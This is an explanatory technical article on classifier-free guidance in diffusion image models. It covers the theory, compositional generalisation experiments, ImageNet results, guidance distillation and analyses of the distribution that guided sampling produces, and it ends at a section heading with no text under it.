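# Classifier-free guidance in diffusion models: what it does, and whether it can supply combinations the model has not learned

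## Diffusion models and combinations they have never seen

Classifier-free guidance steers a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, toward a requested label or text prompt. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) introduced it as a way to trade some of the variety in a model's images for higher quality in each one. At every step of producing an image, the trained network makes one prediction with the request and one without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference. Exaggerating it more usually gives cleaner images that fit the request better. People disagree about whether guidance can also produce an image the model has not learned to make, such as one with a familiar colour on an object of a familiar size when no training image paired the two.

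### From noise to image

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. Training starts from the other end, with clean images and a fixed recipe for spoiling them. In the version that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) set out in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, the recipe has 1,000 steps, and each step shrinks the pixel values slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise. Nobody has to run the steps one at a time, because a sum of Gaussian noises is again Gaussian. A single formula jumps from a clean image x₀ to its noised version at step t:

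xₜ = aₜ x₀ + σₜ ε

Here ε is standard Gaussian noise with the same dimensions as the image, and aₜ² + σₜ² = 1. At small t, aₜ is close to 1 and the image barely changes. By the last step, aₜ is close to 0 and the result is almost all noise.

Each training step draws an image, a random t and a random ε, builds xₜ, feeds xₜ and t to the network, and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error between the network's output, called the noise prediction, and the true ε. The prediction can't be exactly right, because many different pairs of image and noise add up to the same xₜ. The mean minimises squared error, so the best possible noise prediction is E[ε | xₜ], the mean of all the noise that could have produced this xₜ, as Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*. Subtracting the predicted noise gives an estimate of the clean image, which is also an average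 and is blurry at high noise levels.

This is why generation takes many steps. The sampler starts from pure noise and repeats

xₜ₋₁ = (xₜ − (βₜ/σₜ) × noise prediction) / √(1 − βₜ) + a little fresh noise

where βₜ is the variance of the noise that step t added during the spoiling. Ho and colleagues let it rise from 0.0001 to 0.02, so each step removes only a small share of the predicted noise, and the network then predicts afresh from a slightly cleaner image. Lai and colleagues describe the result as a passage from coarse to fine: early steps set the global structure and later ones add detail.

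### The score

Most of the theory of guidance describes the same prediction in terms of the score. If p(xₜ) is the probability density of noised images at step t, the score is the gradient of its logarithm, ∇ log p(xₜ). It gives the direction in which a small change to the image makes it more likely fastest. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2020) built a general framework on the fact that the score at every noise level is all you need to know about the data to run the noising process backwards.

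The link to the noise prediction takes two lines. For a single known clean image, xₜ follows a Gaussian centred on aₜ x₀, and the score of that Gaussian is −ε/σₜ, a formula that *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) gives in compact form. Averaging over all the clean images that could lie behind xₜ turns this into the score of the whole noised distribution:

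∇ log p(xₜ) = −E[ε | xₜ] / σₜ

The expectation on the right is the ideal noise prediction, so this prediction equals the score multiplied by −σₜ. The two carry the same information, except that the score points toward likely images and the noise prediction points away from them.

For a real network the equality is approximate. Ho and Salimans also point out that the output of an unconstrained network need not be the gradient of any function. Treating a combination of predictions as the exact score of a distribution is therefore an idealisation, and arguments that rely on it may fail where the network is inaccurate.

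### Asking for something in particular

To generate images on request, the network takes a condition c, such as a class label or a prompt, as an extra input. The loss stays the same, but the ideal prediction becomes E[ε | xₜ, c], which corresponds to the score of the noised images that match c. During generation, c stays fixed while the image changes at every step.

Designers can feed the condition c into the network in several ways. The condition can be a list of numbers that a small network converts into an embedding, a vector that influences the layers that process the image. It can be a set of tokens placed in front of the image patches, so a transformer processes them together. It can rescale the network's activations, which is called adaptive normalisation. Text-to-image models commonly use cross-attention, which lets each part of the image use information from the words of the prompt.

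The same network can also predict without any condition. It then receives a placeholder, the null condition, where the label would go, and Ho and Salimans train it on this placeholder some of the time. What it estimates in that case is the score of all training images pooled together. In terms of the labels,

E[ε | xₜ] = Σ p(c | xₜ) E[ε | xₜ, c]

so the unconditional prediction is an average of the conditional ones, each weighted by how probable its label is given the noisy image. The sum runs over labels in the training data and no others.

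### Three kinds of circle, and a fourth

The standard small example comes from Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*. Their images are 32 pixels square and show one circle at a random position. The circle's size and colour are treated as concepts, meaning properties that can vary independently of the rest of the image. With two sizes and two colours, there are four classes. Park and colleagues trained diffusion models on 2,048 images each of large red, large blue and small red circles, and then requested a small blue one. The training images included small circles and blue circles, but none that were both. To score the results, they trained separate classifiers to identify the size and colour of each generated circle.

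The condition in this experiment is a short vector that gives the circle's colour as red, green and blue intensities, and its size as a number. That choice matters more than it may seem. Suppose the condition had instead been a bare class index, with its own independent embedding for each of the four classes. The embedding for small blue would never have received any training, and the network would have no way of knowing that it has anything to do with blueness or smallness. With separate numbers for colour and size, the request for a small blue circle is at least made of parts that the network has processed before. (For the null condition Park and colleagues used a vector filled with −1. The more obvious choice, zeros, lay too close to colours that the model could interpolate to.)

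At high noise, where xₜ carries little information about the class, the unconditional prediction is an average that gives each of the three classes (large red, small red and large blue) about a third of the weight. Red circles therefore make up about two thirds of the average, as do large circles, while small blue circles contribute nothing.

The training loss also doesn't determine what the conditional prediction should be for small blue, because training never evaluates it there. *CoInD* (2025), a paper on combining attributes in diffusion models, explains the problem in terms of likelihood. Training fits the distribution of images for every combination in the data, but has no samples of the others. In the paper's experiments, models trained on only some combinations of attributes struggled with the rest.

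However, networks tend to vary smoothly with their inputs, so their output at a new condition is not arbitrary. *Conditional Flow Models Convert Epistemic Uncertainty into Apparent Aleatoric Variance* (2026) observes that smoothing across conditions links generation problems that would otherwise be separate. The prediction for small blue circles is therefore influenced by what the model learned from similar conditions. It may combine the size of the small red circles with the colour of the large blue ones, which would be correct, or it may stay close to one of these conditions and produce, for instance, a small red circle. Architecture probably matters too. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) reviews work that attributes a model's novel images to built-in features such as convolutional weight-sharing, though its own experiments keep the architecture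 fixed.

An ordinary conditional model can fail to compose attributes, but sometimes the borrowing works very well. *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* (2025) reports on a task much like the circle task, with three two-valued attributes: size, circle colour and background. The training set had 50,000 images from each of four classes, a starting class and the three that differ from it in a single attribute. The model then produced accurate images of all four missing classes, including the one that differs from the starting class in all three attributes.

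Part of the difference may lie in the labels. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on simple shapes with exact numerical conditions, and the models composed reliably. When they replaced the numbers with coarse two-way labels, composition became less stable. When they instead randomly deleted each factor from the label 10% of the time, several unseen combinations failed. Doing both gave the worst results. Real captions are both coarse and incomplete, so results from toy circles may not carry over to large text-to-image models.

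### Three tests that are easy to confuse

People use "outside the training data" for several kinds of request, and a model can handle one kind but fail at another. In the circle task, a small blue circle is an unseen combination of familiar values. A medium-sized or purple circle requires an unseen value inside the training range. A circle larger than any in training requires a value outside that range, which is extrapolation.

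Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, ran all three with guidance off, so their results reflect the models alone. They trained on circles with whole-number radii from 5 to 20 pixels. On unseen radii within that range, such as 12.5, the models were right 96.8% of the time. On radii outside it, accuracy fell to 51.5%. That average combines successes and failures, since the models from all three training runs could handle radii up to 24 but failed from 27 on.

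To test combinations, Sethi and colleagues laid out a grid of values for two properties and withheld some of the cells from training. A model of position and size trained on 75% of the cells produced the correct size in 99.7% of images for withheld cells. It did so in 21.8% of images when the requested size was out of range, and in 2.8% when the position was too. They call a withheld cell within the range "compositional interpolation", a reasonable name that is easy to confuse with the case of the in-between radius.

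Some unseen combinations are harder than others. With only 25% of the cells in training, the same pair of properties gave 46.3% accuracy for size. For colour and shape, accuracy on withheld combinations was near 40% when each shape had appeared in about two colours, and 100% when it had appeared in six or more. By this measure the circle task is hard, because blue has appeared in only one size and small in only one colour, even though three of the four cells are in the training set.

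The width of the gap in the training data matters for in-between values too. A radius of 12.5 has neighbours at 12 and 13. In *Going beyond Compositions, DDPMs Can Produce Zero-Shot Interpolations*, Deschenaux, Krawczuk and colleagues (2024) left a much wider gap, training only on clearly smiling and clearly unsmiling faces and then generating mild smiles. To do this, they had to change the sampler to steer toward both labels at once. They treat this as a different ability from composition because mild smiles were absent from training, whereas composition requires every individual value in the request to have appeared there.

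All of this requires knowing what the training set contains. Outsiders usually don't know that for a large text-to-image model, and a picture that looks like a novel combination may closely resemble some of the training images, which is why researchers rely on circles.

### Being able to, and doing so when asked

If a model asked for a small blue circle draws a small red one, it may be unable to make small blue circles, or it may be able to make them but have misinterpreted the request. Park and colleagues borrow cognitive science's distinction between competence and performance to describe this difference. For example, a bilingual person who speaks only one language all day still knows the other.

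By their definition, a model has the capability to alter a concept if, starting from any class in its training data, it can produce images of the class that differs in that concept alone. The definition does not specify how the request reaches the model, so an experimenter may try something other than the ordinary prompt. One method is overprompting, which here means entering a more extreme colour than the one wanted. If the usual blue is a muted (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), the experimenter enters values as extreme as (0.05, 0.05, 0.95). The request is then out of range, although the image wanted is not. The other method is a latent intervention, in which the experimenter adds some of the direction for blue to the request's embedding and subtracts some of the direction for large. If either method yields small blue circles, the model had the capability, whatever the plain prompt produced.

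One test used a diffusion model trained on photographs of faces that included no women with hats. When simply asked for a woman with a hat, the model mostly generated women without hats, even after two million training steps. Latent interventions on the same model did produce women with hats.

It is debatable how much help a model can get before its output stops being evidence of what it has learned. Park and colleagues try several strengths for each method, and a large enough change to an embedding may supply the combination rather than reveal that the model had already learned it. Guidance, which changes the sampler's calculations but not the request, raises a similar doubt.

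The question is whether stronger guidance toward "small blue" can produce a small blue circle from a model that has not learned to compose size with colour. Park and colleagues conclude from their experiments that guidance amplifies what a model has learned, so the model must have the capability first. Another view is that adding scores during sampling can itself create combinations absent from the training data. This view draws on work, cited by Deschenaux and colleagues, in which summing the scores of several trained diffusion models improved composition.

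## How classifier-free guidance is trained and applied

Classifier-free guidance replaced an older method that needed a separate image classifier, and its formula is easiest to understand as a rewriting of that method. In generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators before diffusion models, narrowing the range of the random inputs gave less varied but better images. Diffusion models had no equivalent. Ho and Salimans note that the obvious substitutes, such as multiplying the score by a constant or adding less fresh noise at each step, only make the images blurry. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) used a classifier's gradient to trade variety for quality.

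### Classifier guidance

Write ε(xₜ) for a network's noise prediction without a condition and ε(xₜ, c) for its prediction with condition c. Bayes' rule connects the distribution of a class's images to a classifier's probabilities:

p(xₜ | c) = p(xₜ) p(c | xₜ) / p(c)

Now take logarithms, and then gradients with respect to the image. The term p(c) doesn't depend on the image, so it disappears:

∇ log p(xₜ | c) = ∇ log p(xₜ) + ∇ log p(c | xₜ)

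The first term on the right is the unconditional score, which an ordinary diffusion model already estimates. The second comes from a classifier and gives the direction in which a small change to the image raises the log-probability of c fastest. Adding the two can steer sampling toward class c even if the diffusion model was trained without labels.

Dhariwal and Nichol trained such a classifier on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. It has to work on the half-noised images that occur during sampling, so they noised its training images in the same way as the diffusion model's. In terms of noise predictions, the method becomes

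guided prediction = ε(xₜ) − s σₜ ∇ log p(c | xₜ)

Bayes' rule gives a guidance scale of s = 1. When Dhariwal and Nichol tried this with an unconditional model, the classifier assigned the finished images a probability of about 50% for the requested class, but they didn't look like that class to a human. Larger scales raised the probability to nearly 100%, and at a scale of 10 the model's images of Pembroke Welsh corgis were much more convincing.

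Multiplying the gradient by s amounts to raising the classifier's probability to the power s. If the classifier assigns 0.9 to one image and 0.6 to another, the classifier term weights the first 1.5 times as heavily as the second at s = 1 and 58 times as heavily at s = 10. Sampling therefore concentrates on the images the classifier labels most confidently.

Ho and Salimans wanted to get rid of the classifier. Training it is extra work, and a standard pre-trained one generally won't do because it has never processed noisy images. They also had a more serious worry. Following a classifier's gradient is how people construct adversarial examples, images altered slightly to fool a classifier, and the usual measures of image quality rely on a classifier too. Better scores might then partly reflect a fooled classifier. (Dhariwal and Nichol, for their part, reported that they could raise the scale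 tenfold without getting adversarial examples.)

### Two scores in place of a classifier

The equation above also works in the other direction. Rearranged, it gives the classifier's gradient as a difference between two scores:

∇ log p(c | xₜ) = ∇ log p(xₜ | c) − ∇ log p(xₜ)

A diffusion model that accepts both a condition and the null condition estimates both of them. Each score is a noise prediction divided by −σₜ, so the right-hand side equals −[ε(xₜ, c) − ε(xₜ)] / σₜ. Putting this into the formula for classifier guidance cancels the σₜ and leaves

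guided prediction = ε(xₜ) + s [ε(xₜ, c) − ε(xₜ)]

With exact scores, the guided score in classifier-free guidance is the score of a density proportional to p(xₜ | c)^s p(xₜ)^(1−s) at that noise level. However, running all the guided steps does not generally sample from the sharpened distribution of clean images. Ho and Salimans describe the effect more loosely, saying that guidance raises an image's likelihood given the condition and lowers its unconditional likelihood.

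The derivation does not cover combinations missing from the training data. In the circle task, no training image is small and blue, so p(c) is zero for that combination and Bayes' rule cannot be applied. A classifier trained to distinguish the three training classes would have no output for the fourth. Classifier-free guidance can still run on a request for a small blue circle, because the difference between the two noise predictions can be computed for any condition the network accepts. However, one of those predictions is conditioned on a combination the network was never trained on.

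### Training and sampling

One network makes both predictions. It is trained like an ordinary conditional model, except that at each step, with a fixed probability, the null condition replaces the image's condition c. Ho and Salimans describe this as a one-line change to the code. Two separate networks would also work, but sharing one is simpler and adds no parameters. This replacement removes the whole condition, whereas Farid and colleagues, in the experiment on incomplete labels, deleted single factors and kept the others.

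During sampling, the network runs twice at every step on the same noisy image, once with c and once with the null condition. The sampler combines the two outputs with the formula above and uses the result in place of a single prediction. The rest of the denoising step stays the same, so guidance works with many samplers.

Take a single pixel. Suppose the unconditional prediction of its noise is 0.20, the conditional prediction is 0.30, and s = 3. The difference is 0.10, and the guided prediction is

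0.20 + 3 × 0.10 = 0.50

Suppose the pixel's current value is 0.70, with aₜ = 0.8 and σₜ = 0.6. The estimate of the clean pixel is (xₜ − σₜ × noise prediction) / aₜ. This estimate is 0.65 with the plain conditional prediction and 0.50 with the guided one, so guidance makes the pixel darker. If the conditional and unconditional predictions had agreed, guidance would have changed nothing at any scale. Here they disagree, and the guided noise prediction, which is also 0.50, lies outside the range between them. The sampler is therefore using a value that the network did not produce with or without the condition.

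### Two notations

Ho and Salimans start from the conditional prediction and write

guided prediction = (1 + w) ε(xₜ, c) − w ε(xₜ)

With w = 2, the example becomes 3 × 0.30 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.50, the same as before. The two scales are related by s = 1 + w.

| s | w | Guided prediction in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.20 | Unconditional; the request has no effect |
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | Plain conditional sampling |
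| 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.33 | Mild guidance |
| 3 | 2 | 0.50 | The worked step |
| 5 | 4 | 0.70 | The strongest setting in Ho and Salimans's experiments |

Both notations are still in use, which makes published settings hard to compare. Hugging Face's *Guiders*, a documentation page for the Diffusers code library, lists both formulas. The default is the s form with a scale of 7.5, and a switch changes to the original w form, where 7.5 is equivalent to s = 8.5. Krea 2, a text-to-image model released in June 2026, uses the w form, so its recommended scale of 4.5 equals 5.5 in the usual s form, as Hugging Face's *Krea 2* explains. The difference matters most at zero, because w = 0 turns guidance off while s = 0 in the formula discards the prompt.

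### Why no real classifier need lie behind the difference

With exact scores, the difference between the two predictions would be the scaled gradient of a classifier, which Ho and Salimans call the implicit classifier. With real networks, the difference may not be the gradient of any function. A function's changes around a closed loop must sum to zero, because the loop ends where it began. The field (−x₂, x₁) in the plane, for example, circulates around the origin. It can't be a gradient, because the function would have to increase all the way around a circle and still return to its starting value.

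The training loss does not prevent this kind of circulation in a network's output, and subtracting one such output from another does not generally remove it. The guided steps may therefore not follow the gradient of any classifier's log-probability. Ho and Salimans consider this an advantage of their method. They argue that because its steps are not classifier gradients, its good results cannot come from a gradient attack on a classifier.

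The same fact weakens the theoretical case for guidance. Ho and Salimans note that even a classifier properly derived from a generative model through Bayes' rule can perform poorly, and that earlier work generally found directly trained classifiers better. Because they had no proof that the difference between two imperfect predictions would be a useful direction, they tested it empirically.

### FID and Inception Score

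Their tests use two measures, both based on Inception, an image-classification network. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares generated images with real ones. Inception converts every image into a list of features, and a Gaussian summarises the features of each set by their mean m and covariance C:

FID = |m₁ − m₂|² + trace(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

A lower FID is better. A model gets a high FID if its images look wrong, or if they look right but are less varied than real images.

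Inception Score uses the network's class probabilities, and higher is better. Let p(y | x) be the probabilities for one generated image and p(y) their average over all generated images. The score is the exponential of the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between p(y | x) and p(y), which measures how different the two distributions are. It is high when each image clearly belongs to one class and the images together cover many classes. Variety within a class does not raise the score. Dhariwal and Nichol point out that a model that has memorised a small part of the dataset can still score well.

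Neither measure is suitable for testing unseen combinations. FID usually compares a model's output with its training images, so a model that correctly drew small blue circles would get a worse FID. The circle experiments therefore use classifiers for size and colour instead.

Dhariwal and Nichol also report precision, roughly the share of generated images that fall among the real ones, and recall, the share of real images that the generated ones cover. For a class-conditional model at 256 × 256 pixels, classifier guidance at a scale of 1 improved FID from 10.94 to 4.59 and precision from 0.69 to 0.82, while recall fell from 0.63 to 0.52. At a scale of 10, recall fell to 0.32 and FID worsened to 9.11.

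### The ImageNet experiments

Ho and Salimans tested whether their method gave the same trade-off without a classifier. They trained class-conditional models on ImageNet at two resolutions, varied w from 0 to 4, and generated 50,000 images for each setting. In the results below, the 64 × 64 model received the null condition in 10% of training steps, and the 128 × 128 model used 256 sampling steps.

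| Image size | w | s | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 0 | 1 | 1.80 | 53.7 |
| 64 × 64 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.55 | 66.1 |
| 64 × 64 | 1 | 2 | 12.60 | 170.1 |
| 64 × 64 | 4 | 5 | 26.22 | 260.2 |
| 128 × 128 | 0 | 1 | 7.27 | 82.5 |
| 128 × 128 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.43 | 158.5 |
| 128 × 128 | 4 | 5 | 21.53 | 421.0 |

A little guidance improves both the Inception Score and FID. With more guidance, the Inception Score keeps rising but FID gets much worse, because each image is a clearer example of its class while the set has less variety. (Ho and Salimans describe FID as "monotonically decreasing" over this range, but their tables show it increasing.) Strongly guided samples of a class visibly resemble one another, and at w = 3 their colours are oversaturated.

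A two-dimensional example in the same paper, with three classes that are each a round Gaussian cloud, helps explain this. As guidance increases, each class shrinks and moves away from the other two. Guided samples therefore land where the class is easiest to tell from the others, which is not necessarily where most of its training examples were.

The dropout rate is how often training uses the null condition. Rates of 10% and 20% worked about equally well, and 50% was consistently worse. A given w has a weaker effect at the 50% rate, so it is fairer to compare models at the same Inception Score than at the same w. At a score of about 93, the model with 10% dropout had an FID of 3.03 and the one with 50% had 4.34. Ho and Salimans conclude that the unconditional task needs only a small part of the network's capacity.

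The second prediction doubles the computation at each step. At 128 × 128 resolution, Ho and Salimans achieved an FID of 2.43, better than the 2.97 of Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier-guided model at roughly the same number of steps, but they ran the large network twice per step. With 128 steps, which they consider the fair comparison, their best FID was 3.02, slightly worse than the older method's. They also warn that the loss of variety could do harm in deployed systems if some parts of the data are already underrepresented.

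### Guidance in current image models

Those experiments used class labels and small pictures, and FID was best at s = 1.1 or 1.3. Text-to-image models usually run at much higher scales. Without guidance, their images tend to match the prompt only loosely, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026). Qwen recommends 50 steps and a scale of 4.0 for Qwen-Image. Krea (2026) recommends 52 steps at w = 3.5, or s = 4.5, for the base version of Krea 2. Many such models predict a velocity, the difference between the clean image and the noise, instead of the noise itself. The guidance formula stays the same, with velocities in place of noise predictions.

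High scales still make the images less useful as a set. *Fast and Useful* (2026) measured this loss by training classifiers on generated images and testing their accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes. With images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older text-to-image model, accuracy was 32.9% at a guidance scale of 7.5 and 52.1% at a scale of 2. The right scale therefore depends on whether someone wants one good picture or a large, representative set.

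Running the conditional and unconditional inputs in one batch makes guidance faster but takes more memory. The sampler can also save computation by stopping guidance partway through. *How Much To Guide* (2025) found that guiding only the first 30% to 50% of steps gave results similar to guiding all of them. A 50-step run then needs 65 to 75 network evaluations instead of 100.

### Distilling guidance into one prediction

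A more thorough solution, called guidance distillation, is to train a network to produce the guided prediction directly. *On Distillation of Guided Diffusion Models* (2022) introduced a two-stage version, which Lai and colleagues describe. In the first stage, the original model (the teacher) computes guided predictions in the usual way, with two evaluations and a randomly chosen w. A second network (the student) receives the noisy image, the condition and w, and learns to match the teacher's guided prediction in one evaluation. The second stage trains further students to cover the same path in fewer steps. On 64 × 64 ImageNet at w = 0.3, the distilled model had an FID of 14.85 with one step and 5.05 with two.

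FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model from Black Forest Labs, works this way. Users still set a guidance scale, typically 3.5, but the network takes that number as an input and does not need a second evaluation, as *Unlocking Few-Step Diffusion for Faithful Previews* (2026) notes. The larger FLUX.2 dev, with 32 billion parameters, is also guidance-distilled, according to the model card reproduced in Unsloth's *FLUX.2 dev*. By contrast, Black Forest Labs (2025) offers FLUX.2 flex for developers who want to control the guidance scale and the number of steps.

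Distilled models are poorly suited to studying what guidance adds to a model. With ordinary guidance, an experimenter can set s = 1 and see what the model does alone. A distilled network has learned to imitate guided predictions, so its weights already contain some of guidance's effect. Its scale is also now an input to the network rather than a multiplier, so the network has to extrapolate when the scale is set beyond the values used in distillation.

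Newer methods change what the student learns from or where they apply the guidance scale. *ViLFlow* (2026), a system that generates text about images, trains its student on a weighted mixture of two losses, one for matching the real data and one for matching the teacher's guided velocity. *TeEFusion* (2025) applies the guidance formula to the embeddings of the prompt and the null prompt instead of the network's outputs, and trains the student to turn the blended embedding into the guided prediction. The blending resembles Park and colleagues' latent interventions on the circle model, except that here the network trains on the altered embeddings.

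Guidance is also important for distilling a model to run in fewer steps. The base version of Z-Image, a text-to-image model with about 6 billion parameters, needs around 100 network evaluations per image with guidance, while its distilled Turbo version needs 8. *Z-Image* (2025) attributes most of the student's ability to generate images in few steps to the guidance term in the distillation loss. The other term, which matches the student's distribution to the teacher's, mainly keeps training stable and removes artifacts. *IB-Flow* (2026) agrees that guidance drives this kind of distillation, but attributes over-conditioned images to the usual practice of holding the guidance scale constant.

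Cutting steps often saves less time than the step count suggests. For GLM-Image, *Four-Step Text-Bearing Image Generation via Distillation with Local Response Regularization* (2026) reports 5.8 seconds per image with the 50-step teacher and 1.7 seconds with a four-step student. The saving is limited because text encoding and other fixed work take the same time in both. Variety is another reason to keep the slower models. For the small FLUX.2 klein models, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025) recommends the four-step distilled versions for real-time use, and the 50-step 9B base version for research and "maximum output diversity".

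## What guided sampling produces, and why it improves images

Guided sampling does not draw from the sharpened distribution, the density proportional to p(x | c)^s p(x)^(1−s), even if the network's predictions are perfect, although people often say it does. Researchers can say exactly what it produces in only a few simple cases, and they still disagree about why the images look better.

### Noising and sharpening do not commute

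A sampler ends at the right distribution when all the scores it follows come from one clean distribution, noised to each level. To sample the sharpened distribution, it would need scores from a distribution that was sharpened first and then noised. Guidance sharpens after the noise is added, using the network's estimates of the scores for the noised conditional and unconditional distributions.

A case with one number per image makes the difference visible. Suppose the conditional distribution is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the unconditional distribution is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4, and s = 3. Multiplying powers of such densities adds their inverse variances, each weighted by its power. The sharpened distribution therefore has an inverse variance of

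3 × 1 − 2 × 1/4 = 2.5

and a variance of 0.4. Now take the noise level at which aₜ² = σₜ² = ½. Sharpening first and then noising gives a variance of ½ × 0.4 + ½ = 0.70. In the order that guidance uses, noise leaves the conditional variance at 1 and brings the unconditional variance down to 2.5, and sharpening then gives 1 / (3 − 2/2.5) = 0.45. The guided score at this level belongs to a distribution that is too narrow.

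The effect on the finished samples depends on the sampler. The sampler described earlier adds fresh noise at each step. A deterministic sampler, such as DDIM, adds none, so each starting noise leads to one fixed image. Without guidance, both kinds produce the same distribution if the steps are small enough.

In the Gaussian case, a deterministic sampler multiplies its starting number by a factor. Because the starting noise has variance 1, the factor is 1 for the conditional distribution, which has variance 1, and 2 for the unconditional distribution, which has variance 4. Guidance adds the small steps for both with weights 3 and −2, so the factors are raised to those powers and multiplied, giving 1³ × 2⁻² = 1/4. The output then has a variance of 1/16, less than a sixth of the sharpened distribution's variance. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (Soiffer, Squires and colleagues, 2026)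 proves the general rule for zero-mean Gaussians, which is that the deterministic sampler multiplies powers of the variances, while sharpening adds weighted inverse variances. In the same example, a sampler that adds fresh noise produces a variance of about 0.27.

Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, had already used a similar pair of Gaussians to show that the two samplers produce different distributions and that neither matches the sharpened distribution. Guided samplers can get the mean and shape wrong as well as the width. In another of their examples, the unconditional distribution has two well-separated clusters and the condition selects one of them. Sharpening barely changes that cluster, since the other has almost no density there, but both guided samplers shift its mean, and the deterministic one also makes it lopsided.

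### What the guided steps add up to

For the sampler that adds fresh noise, Bradley and Nakkiran also split each small guided step into two parts. The first is an ordinary deterministic denoising step for the conditional distribution. The second is a step of Langevin dynamics, a procedure that moves a sample along a score while adding noise. Repeated enough times at one noise level, Langevin dynamics produces samples from the distribution the score belongs to. Here the step moves the sample toward the sharpened distribution at that level, but with a scale of 2s − 1 instead of s. Guidance is thus a predictor-corrector method, which alternates between moving to the next noise level and correcting the sample there.

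In the Gaussian example, s = 3, so the corrector targets a scale of 5, for which the sharpened variance is 0.25. It takes only one small step per level, and the sampler ends with a variance of 0.27, slightly above the target.

The split is exact in the limit of small steps, though calling the corrector's target a sharpened density assumes that both predictions are true scores. The split also doesn't explain why sharpening improves images. If the conditional scores were exact, plain conditional sampling would already reproduce the distribution of real images for a prompt, and sharpening could only make the match worse.

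For deterministic sampling, Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derived an exact formula, again assuming exact scores. The density of finished images is proportional to

p(x | c)^s p(x)^(1−s) × exp(−½ s(s − 1) D(x))

D(x) is the squared difference between the conditional and unconditional scores, added up along the guided path that ends at x and weighted at each moment by the rate at which the forward process adds noise. When s is above 1, the exponential lowers the probability of images whose paths ran through regions where the two scores differ strongly. The worked example confirms the formula. There, D(x) is 2.25x², which adds 13.5 to the sharpened inverse variance of 2.5 to give 16, the inverse of the variance of 1/16.

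The sharpened distribution is therefore one factor in what guided sampling produces, and not always the larger one. Finding D(x) for a real image requires tracing the guided path back to its starting noise, so the formula is more useful for understanding guidance than for predicting its output.

### Dimensions and well-separated classes

*Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance* (Lehman Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues, 2025) argues that the distortion guidance appears to cause in these results mostly disappears when the data have many dimensions. Its analysis uses two classes, each a round Gaussian cloud, whose centres move further apart as the number of dimensions grows. The scores are exact, and the unconditional distribution is the true mixture of the two classes.

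Early in sampling, a noisy image could still end up in either class, so the conditional and unconditional predictions differ, and guidance pushes the image toward the requested class. After a certain point, the image's class is settled. The unconditional prediction is an average over the classes, and one class now has all the weight, so the two predictions agree. The remaining steps, which produce the details of the image, run as though guidance were off.

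In the two-dimensional simulations, strong guidance pushed the mean too far and shrank the spread. With 200 dimensions, these effects were practically absent, even at w = 15 (s = 16).

Separation between the classes matters more here than dimension alone. With a thousand independent copies of the worked Gaussian example, one per dimension, every coordinate still ends up with a variance of 1/16, because the conditional distribution lies inside the unconditional one and their scores still differ. Prompts can describe either separate or overlapping classes. Photographs of corgis and of lorries probably form separate clusters, but photographs of corgis on grass lie among those of corgis in general.

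This theory also cannot explain why guided images look better. If guidance leaves the final distribution unchanged, s = 1 gives the same images with half the computation. The improvement must come from something the theory omits by assuming exact scores.

*Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) offers another account, based on class boundaries. In its small two-class experiments, strong classifier guidance bent sampling paths away from the classifier's decision boundary, where the classifier is uncertain. Different classifiers produced entirely different paths, so the result depended heavily on which classifier was used.

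### A detailed conditional model and a crude unconditional one

In the two-class theory, the unconditional distribution is more complicated than the conditional one because it contains every class. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) reverse this in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*. They model the unconditional distribution as a single Gaussian because real networks produce much worse images without a condition than with one. They model the conditional distribution as a mixture of several Gaussians around the same centre. All the Gaussians share one covariance, and the means of the mixture are equally far from the centre. These restrictions allow an exact solution for deterministic sampling.

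In this solution, guidance multiplies both each cluster's offset from the centre and its covariance by s. If the images in one cluster differ from the average image in colour or pose, a larger s exaggerates that difference.

The other part pulls samples together. The guided steps are the correct ones for turning noise of variance s into this magnified mixture, but the sampler starts from noise of variance 1. Large starting noise is therefore too rare and small starting noise too common, so the output favours images close to the one that would grow from a starting noise of exactly zero. Compared with the magnified mixture, the density of an image changes in proportion to

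exp(−(s − 1)|z|² / 2s)

where z is the starting noise that leads to it. Because (s − 1)/2s never exceeds ½, this reweighting cannot become arbitrarily severe, and some variety survives at any scale.

Pfrommer and colleagues looked for both effects in Stable Diffusion 1.5, a FLUX model and class-conditional ImageNet models. Larger scales moved clusters of images along the predicted directions and had no net effect along random ones. They also chose prompts whose unguided images split about evenly between two outcomes, such as a subject facing left or right. As s rose, more of the images matched the outcome of the zero-noise image, though the other outcome did not disappear. (Starting from true zeros often produced badly damaged images, so they used noise without its low frequencies as a substitute.)

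This account conflicts with that of Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues over what happens late in sampling. A single Gaussian cannot match the detail of a mixture, so the conditional and unconditional predictions still differ after the image has settled into a cluster, and guidance keeps exaggerating the cluster's features. The observed exaggeration supports the crude unconditional model on this point. But the assumption of a shared covariance is unrealistic, as Pfrommer and colleagues acknowledge, and it rules out the kind of shrinking seen in the worked example, which comes entirely from unequal variances. Their analysis also assumes that the learned predictions are exact and does not cover conditions absent from the training data.

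### Steering away from a worse model

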